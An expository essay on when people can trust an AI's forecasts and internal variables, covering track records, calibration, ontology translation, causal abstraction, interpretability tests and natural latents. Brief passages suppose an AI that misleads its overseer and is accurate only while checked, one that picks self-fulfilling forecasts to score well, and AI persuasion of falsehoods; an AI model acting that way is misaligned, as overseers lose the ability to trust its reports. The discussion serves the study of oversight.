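The earlier self trusts the later one without knowing what it will conclude. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) adopt the *Vingean Principle*, which requires a theory of trust to allow for a trustor who cannot predict what the trustee will do. The trustor must instead rely on general facts about how the trustee makes decisions.

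Under one definition, you trust an agent if, given the chance to modify it, you would rather leave it as it is than make any of a stated set of possible changes. This covers a person relying on an AI, an AI relying on its own future versions, and an AI that leaves people free to correct it.

Trust in Demski and colleagues' sense can require more than valuing an expert does. An AI that gives complaints slightly too much weight may still handle notices better than the manager would, so she is right to delegate notices to it. But she would remove its concern about complaints if she could, so she doesn't trust it in this sense. If the only modification available were to replace the AI's choices with her own, she would leave it alone.

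Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches. The theorems are about agents that choose whatever action they would have wanted to commit to in advance. Under several assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify its own later choices. One is that the agent already estimates the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it knew which choice that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. They suggest logical induction as a starting point for something more realistic. A 2025 follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, no longer assumes a special class of actions that always succeed in modifying the agent, and instead allows any action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

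### When should one inductor trust another?

*Abram Demski*, a mentor's profile from the MATS research fellowship programme, describes a version of the problem that fits the manager's case better, because an AI is not her later self. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and a second represents progress in AI. The question is when the first should trust the second.

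The trade that enforces self-trust doesn't work here. Suppose the human inductor thinks φ improbable even on learning that the AI's price is above 70 cents. A trader in the human market can buy the underpriced contract as before, but it can't sell its share of φ at the AI's price, because that price belongs to another market. It has to hold the share until the deductive process proves or refutes φ. If such sentences are settled often enough, and those the AI prices above 70 cents turn out true at least 70% of the time, the trader profits and the human market has to learn to trust the AI about sentences of that kind. If φ is never settled, the trader never gets paid, and the human market can go on distrusting the AI. Knowing that the AI is a perfect logical inductor wouldn't help, because two inductors can keep different probabilities for a sentence that is never proved or refuted.

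Demski and Anson Berns have been working on this question, as Demski describes in *what comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post. He translates the results of *Deference Done Better* into the setting of logical induction, which yields an abstract criterion for when an AI is trustworthy. He and Berns then test proposed AI designs against this criterion, with Berns concentrating on negative results and Demski on positive ones. Demski hopes the criterion will also help show when a self-improving AI will go wrong, and how people should give an AI feedback on moral questions they are unsure about themselves.

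As of that post, nobody had checked the results properly. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model made by Anthropic, did most of the mathematics, and Demski asked it to verify everything in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. He had not read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the theorems. He asked the AI whether they matched its claims in English, and studied the English proofs himself. Several times this exposed a large gap between the claim and what Lean had verified, and he expects there are more. He claims only "a somewhat good chance" that there are real results of interest, and released the chats and notes while he was still writing his own version.

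Like the manager, Demski was relying on an AI for conclusions he hadn't worked through. However persuasive the AI's argument, Lean accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from its assumptions. But it can't detect that someone has added a convenient assumption, that the formal statement differs from the English one, or that neither describes the world well. Catching these problems takes human judgment, which he calls the bottleneck.

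He also lists limitations that would remain even if all the theorems held. The work is only a scheme for *outer alignment*, meaning it describes what an AI should be trained to do but doesn't show that training would succeed. It also uses a simple decision theory that ignores the value of committing to a policy in advance, and it ignores self-fulfilling prophecies.

The last gap matters to anyone whose forecasts are public. Suppose townspeople fill their baths whenever an AI puts the chance of a water shortage above 0.5, and this raises the actual chance to 0.95. Otherwise the chance is 0.10. Reports of 0.95 and 0.10 are both accurate, because each leads to the probability it states. The expected Brier penalty is 0.0475 for the first and 0.09 for the second, so an AI that picks reports for their accuracy would report 0.95, and its record would look excellent even though its reports made shortages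 likely.

A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose the manager issues a notice whenever the AI's probability of illness is above 0.25, and the probability of illness is 0.02 with a notice and 0.60 without one. Then no report is accurate, because any report above 0.25 leads to a notice, which makes the probability 0.02, and any other report leaves it at 0.60. She can avoid the problem by asking how likely illness would be *if she issued no notice*. But on mornings when she issues one, she can't find out whether the answer was right.

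### What a track record can establish

An AI's forecasting record is the most obvious evidence of whether to trust it. Past events make a poor test because their outcomes may have been in the AI's training data, so the principal should log forecasts only on questions that are still open. Once the outcomes are known, the principal can check whether the AI is calibrated.

Calibration can't distinguish a well-informed AI from one that always reports the yearly average, but a scoring rule such as the Brier score can. Suppose the water is unsafe on 5% of mornings. One system reports 0.05 every day. Another correctly reports 0.02 on nine mornings in ten and 0.32 on the tenth. Both are calibrated, and their expected Brier penalties are 0.0475 and 0.0394. The difference, 0.0081, equals the variance of the second system's reports, so among calibrated forecasters, those whose forecasts vary more receive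 lower Brier penalties.

If the manager only wants to let the AI handle notices, she can test the record more directly. On mornings when the AI would have issued a notice, the water should have been unsafe at least a quarter of the time, and on other mornings at most a quarter of the time. These are the two halves of total trust, applied at a single threshold and using past frequencies instead of her expectations.

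The quiet mornings are easy to check. If the water were unsafe on a quarter of them, the chance of thirty safe ones in a row would be about 1 in 5,600. The warnings take much longer to check. She needs about 180 mornings with a warning to show, by a gap of two standard errors, that the true figure is 0.32 and not 0.25. The AI warns on one morning in ten, so this would take nearly five years, and the engineers will probably have replaced the system by then. Disasters are even harder to check. If missing some kind of contamination were worth −1,000, she should issue a notice at any probability above 1 in 1,000, and she would need about 3,000 mornings without a case to rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence.

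A good overall record can also hide errors that follow a pattern. Suppose the AI reports 0.20 every morning in spring, and the water is unsafe on 2% of dry mornings and 38% of wet ones. If half the mornings are wet, the water is unsafe on 20% of mornings overall, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. But if the manager relies on its report, she stays silent on wet mornings, which has an expected value of −1.52 instead of −1. She should check the AI's record separately for every condition she can observe herself.

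Logical inductors meet this standard in the long run. A trader who bought shares in "unsafe" at 20 cents only on wet mornings would gain 18 cents a share, and an inductor's prices cannot allow such gains to continue indefinitely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any efficient way of choosing questions, the inductor's average error on those questions goes to zero, provided the answer to each chosen question becomes available before the next one comes up. Without that feedback, they prove only that the average error keeps returning to zero, and it may move away from zero in between. Both results also assume that the underlying theory eventually settles the questions, so even an idealised reasoner has a weaker guarantee of accuracy when answers come late, and none when they never come.

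### From questions with answers to questions without

The manager wants to use the AI's record on questions whose answers become known as evidence about its accuracy on questions whose answers don't. This works only if the two kinds of question are alike in whatever makes the AI accurate. *Local Trust* gives the example of a weather service that starts predicting what Nvidia shares will cost in ten years. Its record on rain is no reason to trust its predictions about the share price.

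The change of subject is obvious with the weather service but easy to miss in the town. Suppose the manager thinks it 70% likely that the AI's "unsafe" variable tracks whether the water is harmful and 30% likely that it tracks whether a sample will fail the laboratory's tests. The two hypotheses predict the same results for every morning in her log, so each success is equally probable under both. By Bayes' rule, she should still think it 70% likely after a thousand successes that the variable tracks harm.

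To learn more, she has to find mornings on which the hypotheses make different predictions. She could pay for a full chemical analysis, including solvents, on random mornings. If harm occurs without laboratory failure, or laboratory failure without harm, on one morning in twenty, sixty analyses have a 95% chance of finding at least one such case. If this happens once in ten years, she is unlikely to find one. For some questions, such as whether a plan would turn out well over fifty years, she can't buy an analysis at all.

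An AI with its own aims adds another difficulty. Another version of MATS's *Abram Demski* points out that intelligent agents make observations harder to generalise, because they can break otherwise robust patterns, often on purpose. A pressure gauge that has been accurate for ten years won't become inaccurate just because a reading is important, but an AI that gains by misleading the manager might be accurate only while she is checking.

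### Recognising an expert without being one

People have the same trouble with human experts. Alvin Goldman used the term "novice/expert problem" for the question of how someone without expertise can tell which of two apparent experts to believe. He proposed looking at how well each argues against the other, whether other experts agree, how those who assess experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and what their track records are.

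In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that people often gain knowledge by using criteria like these, but argues that the criteria can justify trusting a new source only if we already rely on others. A person who starts by trusting the wrong sources will apply the same criteria and end up trusting more of them. To use the criteria without relying on anyone, a novice would need the expertise she lacks.

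Agreement among experts is his best example. It is good evidence only to the extent that the experts are independent, and critics of climate science allege groupthink. A layperson can't easily tell whether the critics are right, because scientists have to depend on one another. A biologist takes much of evolutionary theory on trust, and coauthors often can't replicate each other's work. Only someone who knows the field can tell healthy dependence from groupthink. Citation counts don't help much, since members of a closed circle would also cite each other.

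Independence matters just as much for AI systems and may be harder to judge. Suppose safe and unsafe water are equally likely, and five systems, each right 90% of the time, all report that the water is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are all wrong is about 1 in 59,000. If they learned the same mistakes from the same data and always agree, the chance is 1 in 10. A manager who thought, before seeing the reports, that the systems were 80% likely to be independent should put the chance at about 3%, nearly all of it from the possibility that they share the same errors. Adding five more systems would barely change that figure.

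The manager's reliance on the AI's track record fits Levy's argument well, although track records look like an exception when anyone can see the outcome, such as whether it rained. She can't see whether the water was safe, so she compares the AI's forecasts with results from a laboratory she already trusts. Her trust in the AI therefore depends on her trust in the laboratory and has the same blind spot about solvents. She may have good grounds for trusting the laboratory, but scoring the AI against its results can't make the AI more trustworthy than those results.

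### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Goldman's first criterion, skill in argument, is the least reliable. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who aren't skilled debaters, because laypeople notice smoothness and familiarity with the subject. An industry's paid advocate can acquire both, and an AI could too.

The more often the AI could convince the manager of something false, the less she should learn from being convinced. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a main needs replacing. A human engineer arguing for replacement would persuade her 80% of the time if the main needs it and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so being persuaded should raise her probability to 0.8. Now suppose an AI would persuade her 95% of the time if the main needs it and 90% of the time if it doesn't. Being persuaded should then raise her probability only to 0.51. The AI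 is more persuasive than the engineer in both cases, but its success is weaker evidence because it would persuade her almost as often when the main doesn't need replacing.

An AI might instead be much better at defending true claims than false ones, and then being convinced by it would still be some evidence that its claim is true. Testing this would require randomly assigning the AI to argue for true or false answers and comparing how often each side won.

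Demski notices a similar problem in mathematics. An impressive formal model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard, because building one took a lot of work. Now that an AI will produce one on request, he thinks it is much easier to fool yourself with mathematics.

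## What must a translation between two ontologies preserve?

Even if the manager trusts the AI's beliefs completely, a bad translation into her own variables can turn them into a bad decision.

In a small version of the manager's problem, the AI distinguishes three hidden states of the water and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which nobody could improve on. The manager can supply the water or shut it off. Supplying safe water is worth 1, supplying unsafe water is worth −2, and shutting it off is worth 0. She knows that the water is safe in the first state and unsafe in the second, but she doesn't know whether it is safe in the third.

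- If the third state is safe, supplying the water has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1, so she should supply it.
- If the third state is unsafe, supplying the water has an expected value of 0.5 − 1.0, or −0.5, so she should shut it off.

If she thinks the third state is safe when it isn't, she will make the wrong choice even with perfect probabilities. As with the mislabelled variable, checking the AI's forecasts won't reveal her mistake.

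An exact translation is a function c that assigns each of the AI's states, s′, to one of the manager's states, s. Her credence in s is then the total probability of the AI states assigned to it:

credence in s = Σ P_AI(s′), summed over every s′ with c(s′) = s

A probabilistic translation gives the probability T(s | s′) that her state is s when the AI's is s′:

credence in s = Σ T(s | s′) × P_AI(s′), summed over every s′

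She needs the second kind if the AI's state doesn't settle whether the water is safe, or if she is unsure how to read it. If she thinks the third state is safe with probability r, supplying the water has an expected value of 0.6r − 0.5, so she should supply it only if r is above 5/6.

### Five standards for a translation

The manager could ask a translation to preserve any of these:

1. Predictions of observations. Her model predicts the same readings from the translated state as the AI's model does from the original.
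2. Answers to questions. When she asks whether the water is safe, she gets the answer that is correct in the AI's state.
3. The effect of new evidence. She reaches the same credences whether she translates first and then updates, or lets the AI update and then translates.
4. The effect of interventions. Her model and the AI's agree about what would happen if someone flushed a main or closed a valve.
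5. The ranking of acts. The act that looks best after translation is the one that is best given what the AI believes.

A translation can meet the first standard and fail all the others. In the week when solvent got into the supply, every reading stayed normal. If the AI has a state for this and the translation assigns it to "safe", the predictions still match, because the manager's model predicts normal readings from safe water and the AI's model predicts normal readings from water with solvent in it. But the manager gets the wrong answer about safety and supplies the water. When people fall ill, she looks for some other cause, and she has no reason under her model to block the drain at the dry cleaner's.

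A general recipe for translations like this is to work out which readings each of the AI's states would produce, then translate the state as whatever the manager would have inferred from those readings. The translation preserves her predictions by construction, but she learns nothing from it that she couldn't have worked out from the gauges.

For answers to be reliable, they should all come from one translation. If the engineers fit separate rules for answering "is the water safe?" and "is there sewage in the mains?" from the AI's numbers, each rule could be right on 95% of mornings, yet the two could contradict each other by answering "safe" and "yes" on the same morning. A single translation that maps each AI state to one complete state of the manager's model can't produce this contradiction, because the answers within a state are consistent.

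A translation that is correct now may go wrong when new evidence arrives. Suppose the third state is a harmless bloom of algae, so the manager rightly translates the AI's probabilities into a credence of 0.7 that the water is safe. Then a sample comes back cloudy. The AI's probability of a cloudy sample is 0.1 for clean water, 0.3 for contaminated water and 0.9 for algae. After it updates, its probability that the water is safe, whether clean or with algae, is 0.23/0.32, or 0.72. The manager has no concept of an algal bloom and thinks safe water is cloudy 10% of the time. If she updates her own 0.7, she gets 0.07/0.16, or 0.44. She should supply the water only if her credence that it is safe is above 2/3, so she shuts off a supply that she ought to leave on. When a translation merges two states in which the same evidence has different probabilities, as this one does, she has to go back to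 the AI and translate again whenever she learns something.

Whether merging states is harmful also depends on the available acts. Suppose the second state is germs and the third is solvent, so both are unsafe. If she can only supply the water or shut it off, she loses nothing by merging them. But suppose she can also supply it with a boil-water notice, which is worth 0.6 if the water is clean or contains germs, and −2 if it contains solvent. At the AI's probabilities, this act has an expected value of 0.08, so it beats shutting off the supply. If the probabilities of germs and solvent were swapped, its expected value would be −0.18. "Unsafe" has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, so a translation into "safe" and "unsafe" can be correct about every state and still not give her enough information to choose the best act.

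The fifth standard is the one that matters for her decision, but she can't check it directly. She would need to know what each of the AI's states is worth to her, and translating values has its own difficulties. The fourth standard is easier to state exactly and, in a network, easier to test.

### Preserving the effect of interventions

The theory of *causal abstraction* describes when a simple causal model is a faithful summary of a detailed one. A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. An intervention fixes one or more variables at chosen values, overriding their equations.

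Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start from an earlier definition, *exact transformation*. It uses two maps: τ turns states of the detailed model L into states of the simple model H, and ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. For every allowed intervention i, the two routes from L to H must end in the same place:

τ(result of i in L) = result of ω(i) in H

One of their examples has 99 voters, in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model records each vote, while the simple one records only each group's total and who won. If the only allowed interventions are running or withholding advertisements, working out the effect on each voter and adding up the votes gives the same result as using the simple model from the start. But if you could also force voter 3 to vote in favour, the simple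 model would have no matching intervention, because fixing one vote doesn't fix the group's total.

Beckers and Halpern show that exact transformation is too permissive. One of their examples can be pictured as two models of a pair of valves. In the linked model, the second valve copies the first, while in the unlinked model the two are independent. If the linked model allows interventions only on the first valve, and the unlinked model allows only interventions that move both valves together, then each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, even though they disagree about what happens if you move the first valve alone. Beckers and Halpern fix this by deriving ω from τ, so that nobody can pair up interventions merely to make the models agree. They also require every state of the simple model to correspond to some state of the detailed one, and the match to hold for any probabilities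 of the background conditions.

The strictest version, *constructive abstraction*, adds that every intervention on the simple model must have a counterpart in the detailed one. It also requires the detailed variables to divide into separate groups, one for each simple variable, with any leftovers ignored. This grouping identifies where in the detailed model each simple variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under corresponding interventions without our knowing this.

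Useful summaries often fall short of this. For example, an object's velocity, height and mass can be summarised as its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing all three variables corresponds to fixing both energies, but fixing the mass alone has no counterpart in the summary, because its effect on the energies depends on the velocity and height. The manager may have to accept a translation with similar gaps, but she should make sure it covers the interventions that she or the AI might carry out.

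### Finding a variable inside a network

A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for each neuron, and researchers can intervene on it at will. But networks usually spread a concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent several concepts, so the neurons don't divide into a separate group for each concept. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to allow for this. Researchers first rewrite the network's state in new coordinates, without losing information, and then look for groups among those coordinates.

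*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. A network receives two pairs of objects and has to classify the pairs as alike or not. They are alike if both contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious algorithm is to compare the objects in each pair, then compare the two results. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's steps, but they found a match after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

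The test is called an *interchange intervention*. The network first runs on an input where the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is "not alike". It then runs on another input where the second pair matches. The experimenter copies the coordinates that supposedly record "the second pair matches" from the second run into the first, and the first run continues with the copied values. If those coordinates do what the algorithm's variable does, the answer changes to "alike". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

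The manager's engineers could do the same with the AI's latent variable 212, by copying its value from a clean morning into a contaminated one and checking whether the forecast changes as her model predicts. But this changes the network and not the water, so it shows only how the AI uses 212 in its calculations. The swap would change forecasts of the laboratory's results in exactly the same way whether 212 tracks the water's safety or just whether the sample will pass the laboratory's tests.

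According to Geiger and colleagues, part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can be wrong. The last requirement is hard for the manager to apply. When 212 stays high in the solvent week, it could be a mistaken belief about safety or a correct prediction that the test will pass. The translation "will pass" fits the network better, since 212 is then never wrong. To call 212 a mistaken belief about safety, the manager needs a reason to prefer the translation that fits less well. That translation might be simpler, or the wider system might treat such cases as errors and correct them. The second reason isn't available if nothing ever corrects 212 for solvents.

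### Translations flexible enough to fit anything

The freedom to choose new coordinates has a serious cost. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the change of coordinates can be as complicated as you like, then any algorithm that performs a task counts as an abstraction of any network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
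- Every layer of the network keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Since each layer keeps all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the layer's state and calculate what the algorithm would do. Since each layer has a state for every output, the map can then put the layer into a state that gives the algorithm's answer. The map is then doing the algorithm's computation, and the network might work quite differently.

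This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. The task is to name the recipient. A flexible map perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to the models, even when their weights were random. It could also match the algorithm to small trained models that had failed to learn the task. In the task with pairs of objects, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

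So the manager may learn nothing about the AI from the engineers' success in fitting a translation. With enough freedom in choosing the translation, they could find "safe to drink" in a network that had never learned anything about water, because the translation itself would compute the answer from the readings.

Geiger and colleagues accept the result and still call any such match an implementation of the algorithm, because it lets you control the network's output in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. A child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing pairs should also be able to solve it with arrows. Many of the trivial matches fail this standard. For example, the map that Sutter and colleagues learned no longer worked well when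 the test sentences contained different names from the sentences used to fit it.

The manager can apply this standard by fitting the translation on dry mornings and testing it on wet ones. She could also fit an equally flexible translation to an untrained copy of the network. If that translation does just as well, the first one's success on the real AI means little. Neither check removes the blind spot about solvents.

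### Are linear maps enough?

Another response is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones such as rotations. This is partly justified because later parts of a network can easily read information laid out linearly. In the experiments with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and the match improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But researchers have found small networks that store information in patterns no linear map can separate, so allowing only linear maps would miss some variables that are there.

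Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how this happens when a network has one direction that separates the inputs and another, unrelated one that changes the output. Suppose one number in the AI is −2 on weekdays and 2 at weekends, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another number is −1 today, and the AI forecasts illness whenever that number is above 0. Someone proposes that the sum of the two is a variable meaning "people will fall ill because it is the weekend". To test this, they copy the sum from a weekend run into a weekday run and leave the difference alone:

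| | First number | Second number | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Weekend | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Weekday with the weekend's sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The second number is now above 0, so the AI forecasts illness. The swap makes the AI appear to infer illness from the day of the week, which it never does.

Sutter and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and found a linear map that seemed to locate a variable for carrying the one. In the sum 27 + 64, replacing the variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind mostly worked. But when they deleted the two dimensions the map had picked out, the model still got 98.8% of its sums right. This suggests that the model barely used those dimensions for addition,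 though it isn't proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The geometry also suggests this, since the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer, whereas the two could line up for a variable the model really used.

Passing an interchange test is necessary but not sufficient for a good translation, even with linear maps. The engineers should also delete the proposed variable and see whether the AI's forecasts get worse.

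### Several translations may fit equally well

An older philosophical argument suggests that even perfect evidence wouldn't single out one translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Rabbit" fits, but so does "undetached rabbit part", since you never see one without the other. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but would first have to translate "same", and could translate it to fit either reading. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers were ever disposed to say, and that no fact would make one of them correct. Hilary Putnam later argued more formally that if you shuffle the objects a language's names refer to, and adjust the predicates to match, every sentence keeps its truth value.

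In a simple version of this problem, the manager's AI has two on/off variables, A and B. A sets off the first of two alarms and B sets off the second. The manager knows that one alarm detects germs and the other detects solvent, but not which is which, and she thinks germs and solvent are equally common. She can translate A as germs and B as solvent, or swap them. Both translations preserve every prediction about the alarms. But when the first alarm sounds, the right response depends on the translation. If A means germs, she should tell people to boil their water, and if A means solvent, she should shut off the supply.

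The manager can find out which variable represents germs by boiling a contaminated sample. If the AI's model predicts that boiling turns A off and leaves B on, then A is germs. Quine's linguist has a harder task, because every further test relies on more untranslated words. The manager can boil water and read gauges without translating anything, since she and the AI already share those acts and observations. These shared acts and observations rule out any swap that would change the model's predictions about them.

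Some ambiguity will remain, but much of it is harmless. If a variable could mean either "the water is safe" or "every litre of the water is safe", someone relying on the AI can pick either meaning and will act the same way. Ambiguity is dangerous when two translations would lead her to act differently and she can't observe anything in time to tell them apart, as with a contaminant that causes disease twenty years later. Variables called natural latents may allow fewer rival translations.

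### When translation adds new distinctions

All five standards take the manager's own ontology as fixed, but a translation might instead teach her a distinction the AI makes and she doesn't. One might then want her to keep the credences she already had, as far as possible. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø gave this idea a precise form in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. When you become aware of new possibilities, the ratios between your probabilities for the old ones should stay the same. For any two old possibilities a and b with positive probability,

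new P(a) / new P(b) = old P(a) / old P(b)

Suppose the manager has considered only two possibilities, clean water with probability 0.95 and germs with probability 0.05. She then learns about solvents and gives them a probability of 0.10. Under this rule, clean water falls to 0.855 and germs to 0.045, which keeps their ratio at 19 to 1. The rule doesn't determine what probability solvents should get. Roussos's proposal uses the expert's report to set it. If she learns to divide an old possibility into finer ones, the rule requires their probabilities to add up to a total that keeps the old possibility's ratio to the others.

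Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the rule fails when a new possibility affects how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In one of their examples, you see your partner going into your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you hadn't considered. An affair now reasonably seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, even though you had already considered both of those possibilities.

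Their objection also applies to finer distinctions. Suppose you are wondering whether a foreign-language film will be a thriller or a comedy, and you then realize that its language may be easy or difficult. Given what you know about the cinema's owner, you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. So you now consider a thriller more likely relative to a comedy, even though you have only noticed a distinction.

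The manager could be in the same position. Suppose one of the AI's variables is the groundwater level, which she had never thought about. It has rained all month, so she thinks the level is high with probability 0.8. She also judges that the water is unsafe on 20% of mornings when the groundwater is high and 2% when it is low. Her credence that the water is unsafe should therefore rise from 0.05 to 0.164, and the ratio of safe to unsafe should fall from 19:1 to about 5:1. A translation that kept her old ratio would discard something useful she learned from the AI.

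A defender of reverse Bayesianism can describe this as two steps. First the manager adds the new distinction and keeps her old ratios, and then she updates on the rain, which she can now see is relevant. That saves the rule, but she knew about the rain all along. Her old credence of 0.05 can serve as the starting point only if it didn't already reflect the rain in some way, and she may not be able to tell whether it did.

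## When is a translation guaranteed to exist?

Quine's linguist could never rule out every rival translation, yet people do learn one another's words. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so they must narrow down its possible meanings before they hear it. The paper looks for conditions that guarantee this kind of agreement. If the manager knows only that the AI's latent variables explain the readings, when can she be sure that they determine the value of one of her own variables?

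### Two models of the same readings

Suppose the town draws its water from either a river or a well. Two gauges, one in the north of the town and one in the south, measure the water's hardness. Both read between 40 and 60 for river water and between 200 and 220 for well water. The manager has a latent variable M, "the source", whose value is "river" or "well". The AI has a latent variable A, which might have dozens of values, none of them named.

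Write X₁ for the north reading and X₂ for the south reading. The simplest version of the theorem has three assumptions.

1. Agreement on observables: the manager and the AI give every pair of readings the same probability.
2. Mediation: once you know the AI's latent, neither reading tells you anything more about the other.
3. Redundancy: you can recover the manager's latent from either reading alone.

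In symbols, these are

P_manager(X₁, X₂) = P_AI(X₁, X₂)

P_AI(X₁, X₂ | A) = P_AI(X₁ | A) × P_AI(X₂ | A)

M = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

Here f₁ and f₂ are the rules for working out the source from each gauge. A *natural latent* is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The source is a natural latent as long as the small fluctuations at the two gauges are independent once you know where the water comes from. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you learn nothing more about a distant chunk from the details of this one. The two observables can also be separated in time. Whether a street has lead pipes could be a natural latent over this month's samples and next month's, because the pipes stay the same while almost everything else about the water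 changes.

### Why the AI's latent must determine hers

Suppose A could take a value, say 17, that left the source uncertain, with a 0.3 probability of river and a 0.7 probability of well. Each gauge reveals the source, so when A is 17 the north gauge reads soft with probability 0.3 and the south gauge reads hard with probability 0.7. By mediation the two readings are independent given A, so the probability that the north reads soft while the south reads hard is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. But the AI and the manager both assign zero probability to that combination, so 17 can't leave the source uncertain.

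The general proof takes the same steps.

1. Fix any value of A, and let p be the probability, given that value, that M equals m.
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) equals m exactly when f₂(X₂) does, so the probability that both equal m is p.
3. By mediation, the probability that both equal m is p × p.
4. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1.

M is therefore a function of A. The AI may draw many distinctions that the manager doesn't, such as between river water in spring and in autumn, but it can't treat river and well water as the same. If A is a natural latent too, then A is also a function of M, and the two variables differ only in how their values are labelled. By the same reasoning, scientists can expect a natural latent in an old theory to carry over to a new one, provided the new theory makes the same predictions about the two observables and explains everything the observables have in common.

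Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that the manager must be able to recover her own latent from each gauge if she wants a guarantee that holds whatever mediating latent the AI uses. Suppose her latent mediates between the gauges, but she can't recover it from the south gauge alone. The AI could then use the south reading as its latent. The south reading mediates between the gauges because, once you know it, the north reading adds no information about it. But it wouldn't determine the manager's latent.

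Readers of the paper pointed out that the converse has to assume that the manager's latent mediates. A constant is a function of every latent the AI could have, so it translates perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the gauges agree. Redundancy alone guarantees a translation. If her latent also mediates, it captures everything the two gauges share.

A variable that fails these conditions may still have a translation, because the AI might happen to have a latent that matches it. But the manager would have to examine this particular AI to find out.

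### Many tosses and few

Exact natural latents are rare. If every combination of readings had a nonzero probability, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) could always be equal only if both were constant. Real gauges sometimes fail, so a soft reading in the north and a hard one in the south is always possible. The theorem is still useful because it tolerates small errors.

The errors are measured in bits of *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Write H(M | A) for the average uncertainty about M that remains once you know A. Then

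H(M | A) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The first error, ε_med, is the information that the two observables still give about each other once you know A. The second, ε_red, is the uncertainty about M that remains when you know only one of the observables, using whichever one leaves more.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias is A. The tosses are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, mostly because of coins that are very close to fair. So the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. This bound can be halved to 0.058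 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly and only the error from the second batch remains. With that much uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, the best guess is wrong less than 3% of the time.

Now suppose each batch has only three tosses. By the same formula, the second batch leaves 0.77 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The bound is then 1.54 bits, which is too high to be informative, because the answer to a yes-or-no question never has more than 1 bit of uncertainty. The majority in three tosses is mostly chance, so someone might explain the coin's behaviour perfectly without having any variable that determines the majority.

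The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observables. The manager could likewise group her gauges into a northern set and a southern set, each of which might reveal something that no single gauge does.

### Removing private noise

A variable can also fail the redundancy condition because it contains noise. Suppose the manager's variable recorded both the source and the result of a coin she tossed in her office. No gauge reveals the toss. But the variable does satisfy the weaker condition that once you have read one gauge, reading the other gives you no more information about the variable. A variable that satisfies mediation and this weaker condition is a *stochastic* natural latent. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* explains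 that these are fairly easy to test for in data, because you only have to look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two.

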